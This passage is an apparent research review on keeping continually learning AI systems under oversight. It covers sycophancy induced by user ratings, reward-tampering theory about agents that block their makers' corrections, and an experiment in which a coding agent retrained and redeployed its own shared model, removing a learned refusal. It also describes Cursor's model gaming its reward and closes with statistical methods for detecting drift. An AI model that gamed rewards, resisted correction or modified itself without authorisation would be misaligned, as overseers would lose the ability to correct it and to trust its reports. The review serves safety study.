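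The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. They describe the result as maintaining helpfulness and safety, but their own scores for both fell.

Nie and colleagues found similar faults in thumbs-up ratings. Users often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after a final answer, so models trained to predict ratings scored long answers above questions. Users also gave ratings at the end of conversations, when flattery and polite farewells are common. The team considered these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help choose training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, although they too judged how engaging a reply was.

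Even the annotators' preferences could mislead when a model was optimized too heavily for them. A reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12 of the chat model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, Meta's measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. The two Meta studies support Williams and colleagues' result on gaming feedback but not on targeting vulnerable people, which neither study tested for.

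### When the outputs change the people who score them

A checkers program cannot change what counts as a win, but a chatbot can influence the people whose approval it is trained to earn. If its advice changes what they believe or do, their next ratings reflect that change. Training on those ratings can then make the chatbot more likely to give the same advice, creating a feedback loop between the system and its users.

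People may not notice that they have been misled. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would otherwise choose the worse option, that increase would raise the share to between 56% and 67%. The study shows that ratings can fail to reveal such behaviour, but not that training on ratings produces it, because the researchers gave the advisers their objective.

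Some effects of manipulative answers can last into later decisions. In a study of 120 people, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that such answers changed how much people trusted a model and complied with it. Appeals to authority had the strongest effect, and people took longest to recover from them.

The loop can also work by changing which users stay. Suppose that 60 of a system's 100 users like flattery and 40 dislike it. A flattering system starts with 60% approval. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, approval rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, although nobody has changed their mind and the system is no better. The next round of training then favours flattery even more strongly.

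The text of the conversations creates another feedback loop. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before their reward model scored them, so that it could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns.

These studies cover separate parts of the loop. None followed the same real people while a model changed them, learned from their new ratings and changed them again.

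### The case for user feedback

Users can notice faults that developers did not think to test for. Complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar prompted the check in which OpenAI first measured the rise in mentions of goblins. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the GPT-4o update. The company still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

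Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers, may not share the priorities of a product's users. Annotators' preferences can also go out of date. In Nie and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on earlier data agreed with annotators' choices in later live conversations 50–55% of the time, close to chance. For the last batch, adding the new data raised agreement from 54.6% to 66.9%.

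The best evidence that feedback can correct a system comes from programming, where users soon find out whether a suggestion works. Cursor trained its Tab model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, getting about the same amount of help with fewer interruptions.

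But training on real use did not prevent gaming. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Cursor's Composer model. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding bad scores. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor corrected both rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because people trying to finish their work will object.

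That argument depends on users being able to see the fault before they rate the response. A programmer can run the code, but someone who receives flattering advice about a relationship or a business plan may not learn for months that it was bad. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI kept using such data as evidence, but said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when users in a trial liked the model.

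## In what sense does a system that keeps learning escape human control?

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update of April 2025 because people noticed the model's flattery and the company still had the earlier version. Control can fail because people cannot predict what a learning system will do, because they notice a change too late to correct it, or because the system acts to keep or alter the figure of merit that guides it. Wiener warned mainly about the first two. A later mathematical theory shows that some agents able to change their own figure of merit would replace it with one that is easier to satisfy, while others would defend it, even against their makers.

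### Wiener's argument

Wiener wrote that machines that learn "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker, who no longer understands many of the steps by which they reach their conclusions. His evidence was the checkers program, which could already beat its programmer. The program used a fixed list of factors, but its opponents reported that its tactics, and even how it weighted those factors, showed originality. Wiener was rejecting the view, held by many people in 1960, that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that people could therefore always step in and change what it did.

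Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but argued that the understanding could come long after the machine had finished its task. A driver may see a wall and brake, but too late to avoid hitting it. For this to happen, the machine only has to be faster than its operators, not more intelligent. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported the same concern about military computers, which might react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement.

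Control therefore requires information as well as a switch. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but do not report their position, so that he cannot stand. An operator with a working switch may likewise not know "when to turn it off". Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The damage depends on the whole delay:

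unwanted bottles = daily output × (days to notice + days to decide + days to stop).

Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day, and the owner takes 180 days to notice the problem, two to decide what to do and one to shut the factory down. By then it has made 1.83 million unwanted bottles. An instant off switch would have prevented 10,000 of them, but noticing the problem in half the time would have prevented 900,000.

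If people cannot count on intervening in time, they have to get the machine's purpose right at the start. Wiener wrote that they had better be quite sure it is "the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learns military strategy from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he had already written in a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, which did not print it at the time, that machines would do what people ask of them, not what people ought to ask.

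This conclusion depends on how easily people can intervene. A flawed purpose is less dangerous when people can see its effects and correct it, as OpenAI did within days of finishing the GPT-4o release. Getting the purpose right matters more as the machine's actions become faster, harder to observe or harder to reverse.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient. He thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible, and recalled Greek philosophers who must have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. This argument is weaker because a slave has aims of his own and a machine may not, whereas the bottle factory could bankrupt its owner without having any.

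### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

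In the interview material that Burck published four years later, Samuel did expect programs to modify their own rules, modify the way they modify them, and design more powerful machines. But he thought people would first have to show them how, which would take still greater human understanding, and that people would therefore remain in charge.

Samuel and Wiener were partly talking past each other, because "put in" can refer to where a result comes from or to whether anybody foresaw it. Someone who writes a program to multiply two 50-digit numbers has put in everything needed to produce the answer but does not know what the answer will be. Samuel's claim was about origins, and Wiener could accept it without giving up his claim about foresight. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. His example was the Devil in the Book of Job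 and *Paradise Lost*, who owes all his powers to God yet seems to be in a real contest with him. Samuel was in a similar position, since he had built the program that beat him.

Samuel and Wiener also agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Samuel said the program beat him because of its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This is close to Wiener's premise about speed. Samuel had also insisted on setting the sign of the piece-advantage term himself, since with the wrong sign the program would have learned to lose, so in practice he took the care over purpose that Wiener recommended. His point that machines have no will answers the comparison with slaves, but not the example of the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner asked.

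Samuel and Wiener's main disagreement was over whether people's understanding keeps up with a machine's ability. Samuel thought that people must understand a skill better to teach it to a machine than to exercise it themselves, so control would grow with ability. Wiener thought that automatic learning could improve a machine's performance while its makers understood less of how it worked. Today's language models support Wiener's view, because developers can train a model with billions of weights without being able to read its policy from them.

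Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck described early devices of this kind, such as the Perceptron, which strengthened its connections after successful responses. Neural networks have since become the main approach in AI. They have weakened Samuel's assumption that understanding must come first, although they do not reproduce the brain.

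Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind two decades later. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier, more hopeful papers, he called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and objected to blaming the computer for human failings. Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but most ran fixed programs, so their record was a poor test of a warning about machines that learn. Samuel's point about responsibility is stronger, since people choose the score, the training and the moment of release, and Wiener addressed his warning to those people.

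### Unpredicted behaviour and unnoticed change

Failing to predict a system's behaviour is often harmless, and its makers would learn little from a learning system that never surprised them. Samuel could not predict his program's next move, but he knew it would be legal and chosen to win. It is more serious to be wrong about the kind of thing a system will do. Cursor's engineers expected their coding model to get better at programming, but it also learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls. They could still correct the reward once they had found the problem.

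A frozen model can also surprise people, but it stays the same while they investigate. If it gives a strange answer on Monday, they can test the same weights with the same question on Friday. A system that keeps learning may have changed by then, so investigators who did not save Monday's version may be unable to reproduce the fault or find out when it began. Such a system can also change quickly. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent became unsafe within about ten rounds.

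Unpredicted behaviour and unnoticed change can occur separately. A developer may expect a system trained on ratings to become more flattering but not notice when it happens, or a user may report an unexpected fault within minutes. Neither failure requires the system to represent its own figure of merit or plan around it.

### Agents that can change their own utility function

The theory of self-modification begins with an agent that can plan changes to itself. Its figure of merit is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to what has happened so far, and the agent chooses the actions that lead to the highest expected total. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives each action two parts, one that affects the world and one that can replace the agent's utility function or policy. Ordinary learning does not count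 as self-modification here, because a program that updates its estimates by a fixed rule is still following one policy, even though its actions change with experience.

Each step earns a utility u between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less by a factor γ:

value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

If every step earns the same u, the value is u/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is therefore 10.

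Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent earns 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and wins 60% of its games. If it used the bug, its moves would no longer affect its score, and it would win only 5%.

Suppose also that its makers realise they should have rewarded games that help beginners learn. They try to install a new function, under which the agent would earn an average of 0.8 per game but win only 30% of its games. The agent can block this correction, but doing so would make it lose its next game. The table gives the value of each action under three ways of judging the future.

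| Action | Judged by whichever function will be in force | Judged by the present function, foreseeing changed play | Judged by the present function, ignoring changed play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the function alone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Use the bug | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Accept the makers' correction | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Block the correction | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

An agent that judges by the future function uses the bug. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent hedonistic and prove that no policy can score higher for it than switching to a function that always returns the maximum. Afterwards it may play any moves, and its only remaining goal may be to survive and keep anyone from restoring the old function. A milder possibility is that it is indifferent to being shut down. In the example, it would accept the makers' correction rather than block it, but only because the new function is easy to satisfy.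 It would block a correction that gave it an average of 0.4 per game, which would be worth 4.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it judges by its present function and foresees how its play would change. Such an agent leaves the bug alone because 0.5 is less than 6. By the same reasoning, it blocks its makers' correction because 5.4 is more than 3. The calculation counts only how many wins the change would lose, regardless of whether the change comes from a bug or from the makers.

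The agent in the last column also uses its present function, but it assumes that it will keep playing as it does now. Everitt and colleagues call this agent ignorant. Using the bug appears to the agent to make no difference, so it may use the bug by accident and become a bad player without having a reason to. It also has no reason to give up anything to block a correction.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent of this kind will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues later removed that condition. A realistic agent may make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster, but every later version still acts optimally according to the original function.

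This is a problem for systems meant to keep learning what to value. Suppose the makers give a realistic agent a rough utility function and plan to refine it through experience. Each refinement would make the agent pursue something other than its present function, so by that function it would do better to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues point out the same problem with exploration. Trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the expected score, so the agent may remove its own tendency to explore. Ordinary continual learning, such as getting better at chess, does not have this problem because it serves the present function.

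The theorems assume a perfectly rational agent that knows what each modification would do and can make any modification at any time. The language models that trained on their own votes were not such agents, because a separate program computed the reward and changed the weights, and the models did not choose between utility functions. The theorems show which choices would be best for a capable planner, but not how likely a given training method is to produce one. They also do not rule out an agent that keeps its utility function but makes the chess program report wins that never happened.

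### What later work on reward tampering changed

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats changing the reward function and feeding it false information as separate problems. It does not count exploiting a reward function as it stands as tampering. By that definition, the model that answered 0 to every question was gaming its reward, not tampering with it. The distinction is harder to apply to self-evaluation than to chess, because the model's own answers are the information the program uses to compute the score.

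Some of the paper's examples are real. In certain versions of Super Mario, a particular series of moves lets a player run any code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and neglected food and sleep. The paper also mentions an unproven suggestion that social media algorithms affect users' emotions to collect more likes. The problem is clearest when a system learns in the same environment where its reward is computed, as systems that learn in use usually do.

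By the researchers' definition, an agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. They drew diagrams with arrows showing what can influence what. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the reward function to its reward, the agent has no incentive to tamper with the function. A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible influence.

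Their main example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

reward = (d × diamonds in the goal area) + (r × rocks in the goal area).

The makers want diamonds, so the right settings are d = +1 and r = −1, but the function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip either setting by standing on it. The table shows what each type of agent does. The scores are for a simplified case with two rocks and one diamond, where the settings start at d = −1 and r = +1 and only the final position counts.

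| How the agent plans | What it does | Final score by its own settings | Score by the makers' settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will observe | sets d and r to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses the present function and foresees later changes | avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses the present function and ignores later changes | lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

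The agent whose own score is lowest is the only one that does what its makers want. It resembles the agent described in the 2016 paper as ignorant and prone to damaging itself. The later analysis shows that ignoring future changes can be useful, because it removes the agent's reason to resist correction. However, the agent also won't protect its function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether makers care more about protecting the function or being able to change it. Whether an advanced agent would defend its goals therefore depends partly on how its makers have it evaluate the future.

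They also describe agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. One treats its makers' true wishes as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence of them. In the grid world, if it considers the user's corrections reliable, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. Another calculates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then pursues that function.

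Both agents may still have a reason to get more information, and could do so in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The agent that treats corrections as evidence also depends on its makers' assumptions about how users' behaviour reveals what they want. If those assumptions ignore manipulation, the agent may misread the answers of a user it has manipulated.

The guarantees rest on assumptions that a real system may violate. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can read the function, an agent may gain by changing it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. For the agents that foresee changes, the guarantees also assume that the function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, an agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

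### A coding agent that replaced its own model

The AI security company Irregular gave a coding agent the means to change the model it ran on, but did not ask it to change the model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes the experiment, which used an open-weights model, meaning that anybody can download and run its weights. One copy of the model ran the coding agent, and another ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same stored weights.

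The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a user could ask it to subtract 1.09 from every rating in a table and put the results in a new column. At the start, the application scored 0% on a set of test requests. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle such requests correctly. They did not mention training, weights or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, tests, training tools and weights, and it could put a new model into service.

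The agent traced the wrong outputs to the shared model, trained that model further and deployed the new version. This replaced the model used by both the application and all future copies of the agent.

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to the training tools and weights. The choice also depended on the model's ability. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Agents were less likely to choose fine-tuning when there was a clear way to fix the application without changing the model.

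Irregular showed that a model updated through further training could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another demonstration, an update removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared weights. Training a model and putting it into service can each be legitimate, but here the combination produced a lasting change that nobody had separately authorised.

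The experiment does not show that the agent wanted to change itself. The model lacked knowledge of kelp, and fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model something new, so the agent had an obvious task-related reason to fine-tune it. This also replaced the agent because the agent and the application shared weights. If the application had run on a separate model, the same repair would have left the agent unchanged. The agent could also have behaved this way without preferring an easier figure of merit or resisting a correction.

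The agent therefore behaved less like one that defends its utility function than like one that changes itself because it ignores the effects on its later behaviour. This is only an analogy, since the experiment did not establish how the agent weighed those effects. Samuel could have called the retraining a subsidiary intention, derived from the instruction to repair the application. Wiener could have replied that this derivation did not limit the retraining's effects on the other services. The researchers also gave the agent access to everything it needed, so the experiment does not show how often such retraining would happen in an ordinary company.

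To look for intent, researchers would have to separate the repair from the change to the agent. They could offer the agent two repairs that work equally well and take equal effort. One of them would also alter the model that runs the agent or the test that scores it. If the agent consistently chose that one, the task alone would not explain the choice.

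## How can harmful drift be noticed while the system is changing?

The most dependable way to notice harmful drift is to keep testing the system, for as long as it learns, against answers or judgements that its learning cannot alter. This requires statistics designed for repeated testing. Methods that don't need correct answers can cover far more of the system's work, but their assumptions may fail as the system changes. Forecasting the system's behaviour or monitoring its internal mechanisms might give earlier warning, but both approaches are at an early stage.

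### Why a test before release expires

A safety test applies to the version tested, so its result can go out of date once the system starts learning from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months, it updates its weights based on which suggestions users accept, reject or correct.

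During that time CodeBot may become better at exploiting vulnerabilities, because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Its refusals may also weaken. Some users respond to a refusal by saying, usually truthfully, that they are testing their own systems. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it may start to give way to everyone because it gets good reactions when it does. It may also learn to behave more cautiously under test, because testers' formal, systematic questions differ from ordinary requests. The test results would then no longer reflect how it behaves with users.

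CodeBot illustrates how a test could expire, but it is not evidence of how often this happens. The customer-service agent described earlier, which was safe for its first 50 rounds, is an example from an experiment.

Testers can repeat the test as CodeBot changes, but CodeBot could learn from the test conversations and become better at passing. They can avoid this by testing a copy with its learning switched off. The amount of testing is harder to limit if the system learns separately for each user. With a million users, a test of 500 prompts would require 500 million answers every time.

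Monitors that watch the system in use can become outdated too. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate these monitors on the released version. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may later flag requests that the model has learned to handle properly or miss a new kind of failure.

### How many failures should raise an alarm?

Suppose testers give one system 500 new harmful prompts every day, and that at release it wrongly complies with 1% of such prompts. They should expect five failures a day, or 15 if the true rate rises to 3%. The actual number varies by chance. If each prompt fails independently with probability p, the probability of exactly k failures is

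P(k) = [500! / (k! (500 − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

The testers must choose a number of failures that triggers an alarm. The table compares two choices.

| | Alarm at 11 failures | Alarm at 15 failures |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm on a given day | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| At least one false alarm in 100 days | 74% | 2% |
| Detects a rise to 3% on the first day | 89% | 54% |
| Detects it within three days | over 99% | 90% |

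An alarm limit of 11 works well for a single test, but when the test is repeated daily it causes several false alarms, and staff may start to ignore it. Raising the limit to 15 solves this for 100 days but delays detection somewhat. However, a system that keeps learning has no fixed end date, and over 1,000 days the chance of a false alarm climbs back to 19%.

Small changes are also hard to detect. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, an alarm set at 11 failures goes off on only about one day in seven, even though 50% more harmful requests are succeeding. To detect such a change reliably, the testers have to combine evidence from many days.

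### Tests that can run indefinitely

A sequential test does this while limiting false alarms over the whole period. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the failure rate has risen from 1% to 3%. Each failure multiplies the capital by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each correct refusal multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the true rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is

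(0.01 × 3) + (0.99 × 0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1,

so the capital does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20. Testers who raise the alarm at 20 therefore have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long they watch and however often they look.

A day with 15 failures multiplies the capital by about 720, which is enough to raise the alarm even if the capital is still at its starting value. But an ordinary day with five failures cuts the capital to about 1% of its previous value. After a month of ordinary days, the gambler would have almost nothing left, so the test would react slowly to a real change. Practical tests therefore base the size of each bet on earlier observations, and the bet can be zero while there is no sign of drift.

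*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared a sequential test of this kind with the common practice of rerunning an ordinary statistical test after every new observation. On streams of 1,200 interactions in which nothing had changed, the ordinary test raised a false alarm 75% of the time and the sequential test 3%.

A monitor that rarely raises false alarms can still be slow to catch unsafe conversations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore measures both the share of safe conversations that a monitor wrongly flags and how far an unsafe conversation has gone when the alarm sounds.

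### When the judge changes too

These calculations assume that somebody can reliably recognise a failure. Companies often use another language model for this. A new version of that model may judge more strictly, which makes an unchanged system look worse, or more leniently, which can hide a real decline.

Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already rated. In the main experiments the set had 200 items, and the current judge re-rated one of them after every five interactions. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect these items, so a growing gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones shows that the judge has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge of an assistant's replies, the test detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 interactions. With only 50 items and one rating every 20 interactions,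 it detected the change in four of 60 runs.

Detecting a change is easier than identifying its cause. Li also told the judge to grade more strictly, which made the assistant appear to be getting worse. In 29 of 120 runs, the procedure wrongly attributed the change to the assistant. Waiting longer for evidence from the anchor set before deciding reduced this to 10 runs.

In a self-evaluating learner, an anchor set could reveal that the system's judgement had changed. The update responsible would probably have changed its answers too, since the same weights may produce both, so testers would need independent verdicts on new answers to find out whether they had become worse. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), drift can also arise in the documents a system retrieves, its tools, its users' feedback or its rules for refusing requests.

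### Detecting errors without correct answers

Independent verdicts on a model's predictions are often expensive or late. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a second model, an error estimator, to predict how wrong the first model will be on each input. The estimator only has to rank most of the inputs with large errors above those with small ones, which is easier than predicting the exact error.

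Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases with known answers have large errors. The estimator flags 90 cases, of which 72 really have large errors and 18 do not, so it wrongly flags 1.8% of all cases. Later, with no answers available, it flags 20% of new cases. Then

share with large errors ≥ share flagged − share wrongly flagged = 20% − 1.8% = 18.2%.

This is well above the original 10%, so the system should raise an alarm if the difference exceeds the margin for sampling error. Amoukou and colleagues calculate that margin so that it stays valid under continuous monitoring.

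In their main experiments with artificial changes to the data, the estimators explained at most about a quarter of the variation in errors. The method still detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. On US census data, where the changes were real differences between states and years, the method detected only 48% of the harmful ones, and averaging detected 1%.

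The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of wrongly flagged cases does not rise after release. This held in only about half of the experiments, but in the others the rise was usually less than one percentage point. Amoukou and colleagues could measure this because they had the correct answers, which a company using the method would not have.

### When the estimator ages with the system

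Amoukou and colleagues monitored models that stayed fixed while the data changed. Their estimator uses only the inputs, so it can't detect when a model that keeps learning starts to respond differently to the same inputs. If CodeBot's users make the same kinds of requests in July as in January, the estimator will flag the same share in both months, even if CodeBot has stopped refusing any of them. Retraining the estimator would require new verdicts on CodeBot's current answers.

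Calibration can become unreliable after even a single, deliberate change of model. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a system that was supposed to keep its miss rate below 10%. After a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate rose to 16.4% with settings based on the old model's scores, but stayed at 9.9% with settings based on the new model's scores.

Some later methods use signals from the model itself. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's predictions with those of slightly varied versions of it and treats unusual disagreement as a warning, but the monitored model is still fixed. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies models that keep learning, using image classifiers that update themselves on new, unlabelled images. It treats each model's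 uncertainty (1 minus the probability of its favoured answer) as the sign of a likely error.

Learning can change how a model's uncertainty relates to its errors. TENT, one of the methods Schirmer and colleagues monitored, trains a model to reduce its entropy, so its uncertainty tends to fall whether or not it is improving. Suppose an uncertainty above 0.4 originally indicated a likely error, and learning then halves every value. An error that had an uncertainty of 0.5 now has one of 0.25, so the old threshold misses it. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run 1,000 original images with known labels through each updated model and reset the threshold, which in this example would fall to 0.2.

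With heavily corrupted images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every learning method in the comparison, and it stayed silent when the images had not changed. When the researchers deliberately made TENT learn too fast, the model collapsed and put every image in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards.

But the uncertainty signal failed for methods that update only a model's last layer, because their uncertainty varied too little from image to image. For these methods, Schirmer and colleagues instead measured how far an image was from the typical example of its class. Resetting a threshold can correct for a change in the signal's scale, but it cannot help if a model becomes equally confident in its right and wrong answers. This is a particular concern for language models that train on their own confidence, since several grew more confident as their accuracy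 collapsed. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking their method's main assumption requires labelled data collected while the model is in use.

A small number of correct answers can remove the need for that assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many automatic verdicts with a few true ones. For example, suppose an automatic judge finds failures in 2% of 10,000 answers. People check another 200 answers and find failures in 5%, whereas the judge finds them in only 2.5% of the same answers. The estimate is

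2% + (5% − 2.5%) = 4.5%.

A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the human verdicts measure the judge's error. The human checks must cover the harm in question, and they must continue, since a correction measured in January may be wrong by July.

### Testing paths as well as versions

All these methods detect drift after it has begun. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators also study where a system's learning could lead. Many copies of the system would learn through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a controlled test environment. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. They would pause the learning at regular intervals to measure each copy's capabilities and propensities.

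The recorded paths would also help forecast how copies in use will behave. Suppose evaluators follow 100 copies for 200 sessions, and six end up refusing fewer than 90% of harmful requests. At session 100, ten copies were refusing fewer than 97%, including all six of these. A copy in use that is below 97% at session 100 then has roughly a 60% chance of ending up below 90%, provided that its experience resembles the sandbox. Developers could step in before its refusal rate drops further.

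Pacchiardi and colleagues propose training a monitor to make such forecasts from a system's current state and likely future inputs, and to estimate its own uncertainty reliably. They cite an early example by Bigelow and colleagues, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context window. No one has yet tried the full proposal.

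They concede that forecasts may fail because learning is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of a system differ by 0.001 and the difference doubles every session, it exceeds 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions. Weather forecasts have a similar limit, even though meteorologists know the governing equations well.

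Sandbox testing can also miss a bad outcome. A learning system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves, and which one it reaches can depend on its early experience. If one history in 1,000 leads to a harmful attractor, 500 sandbox runs have a 61% chance of missing it entirely, yet about 1,000 in a million users would encounter it. An attacker could also search for such a history, and a system that recognises the sandbox may behave differently there.

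Both obstacles are easier to find than to rule out. If two copies of a system start almost alike and then diverge, that is evidence of chaos, but no number of copies that stay close together proves that others won't diverge. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it an open, empirical question how serious these obstacles are for any particular system. They recommend starting with systems that already learn within a session or through stored memory.

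### Watching the mechanism instead of the behaviour

Behavioural tests can cover only a sample of the requests a system might receive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests also checking whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour remain intact as the system learns. For example, if researchers knew which 50 features inside a model produce its refusals, a program could inspect them after every update.

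Measuring a trait directly might reveal a problem before any test does. In the toy formula used earlier, the chance of refusal is σ(c − h), where c is caution and h is readiness to follow instructions. Suppose h is 2 and learning reduces c from 10 to 8. Measuring c would show that caution had fallen by a fifth, but a test with 500 harmful prompts would still produce only about one failure on average. If c then fell to 4, the model would comply with 12% of harmful requests.

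In a real model, researchers would have to track internal features instead, but current methods for finding them generally describe a fixed model. After thousands of updates, a feature may play a different role, or the model may refuse through a different mechanism. The Initiative calls for methods that track features through learning and says that mature ones do not exist.

The refusal features that Liu and colleagues kept stable during self-training are a step in this direction. But when the researchers switched off the features they had found in the Llama model, it still refused about half of the harmful requests, so those features don't account for all of its refusals. Their experiments tested whether holding the features steady preserves refusals, not whether a change in them gives reliable early warning.

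### What the NIST proof establishes about fixed safeguards

Even a frozen model needs continued testing, because attackers keep changing their methods. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publicised a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails (rules and filters meant to stop a system from producing prohibited content) is robust against every adversarial prompt.

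Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent and sufficiently powerful set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof. He applies this to the statement "every program that outputs this forbidden prompt is longer than n". The statement is true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them but only finitely many programs of length n or less.

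If the checker could verify one such statement, a simple program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, then output that prompt. The program needs little space to store the number n (about 20 bits if n is a million), so for large n the whole program is shorter than n. It would then output a prompt that no program that short can produce, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify such a statement, even when it is true.

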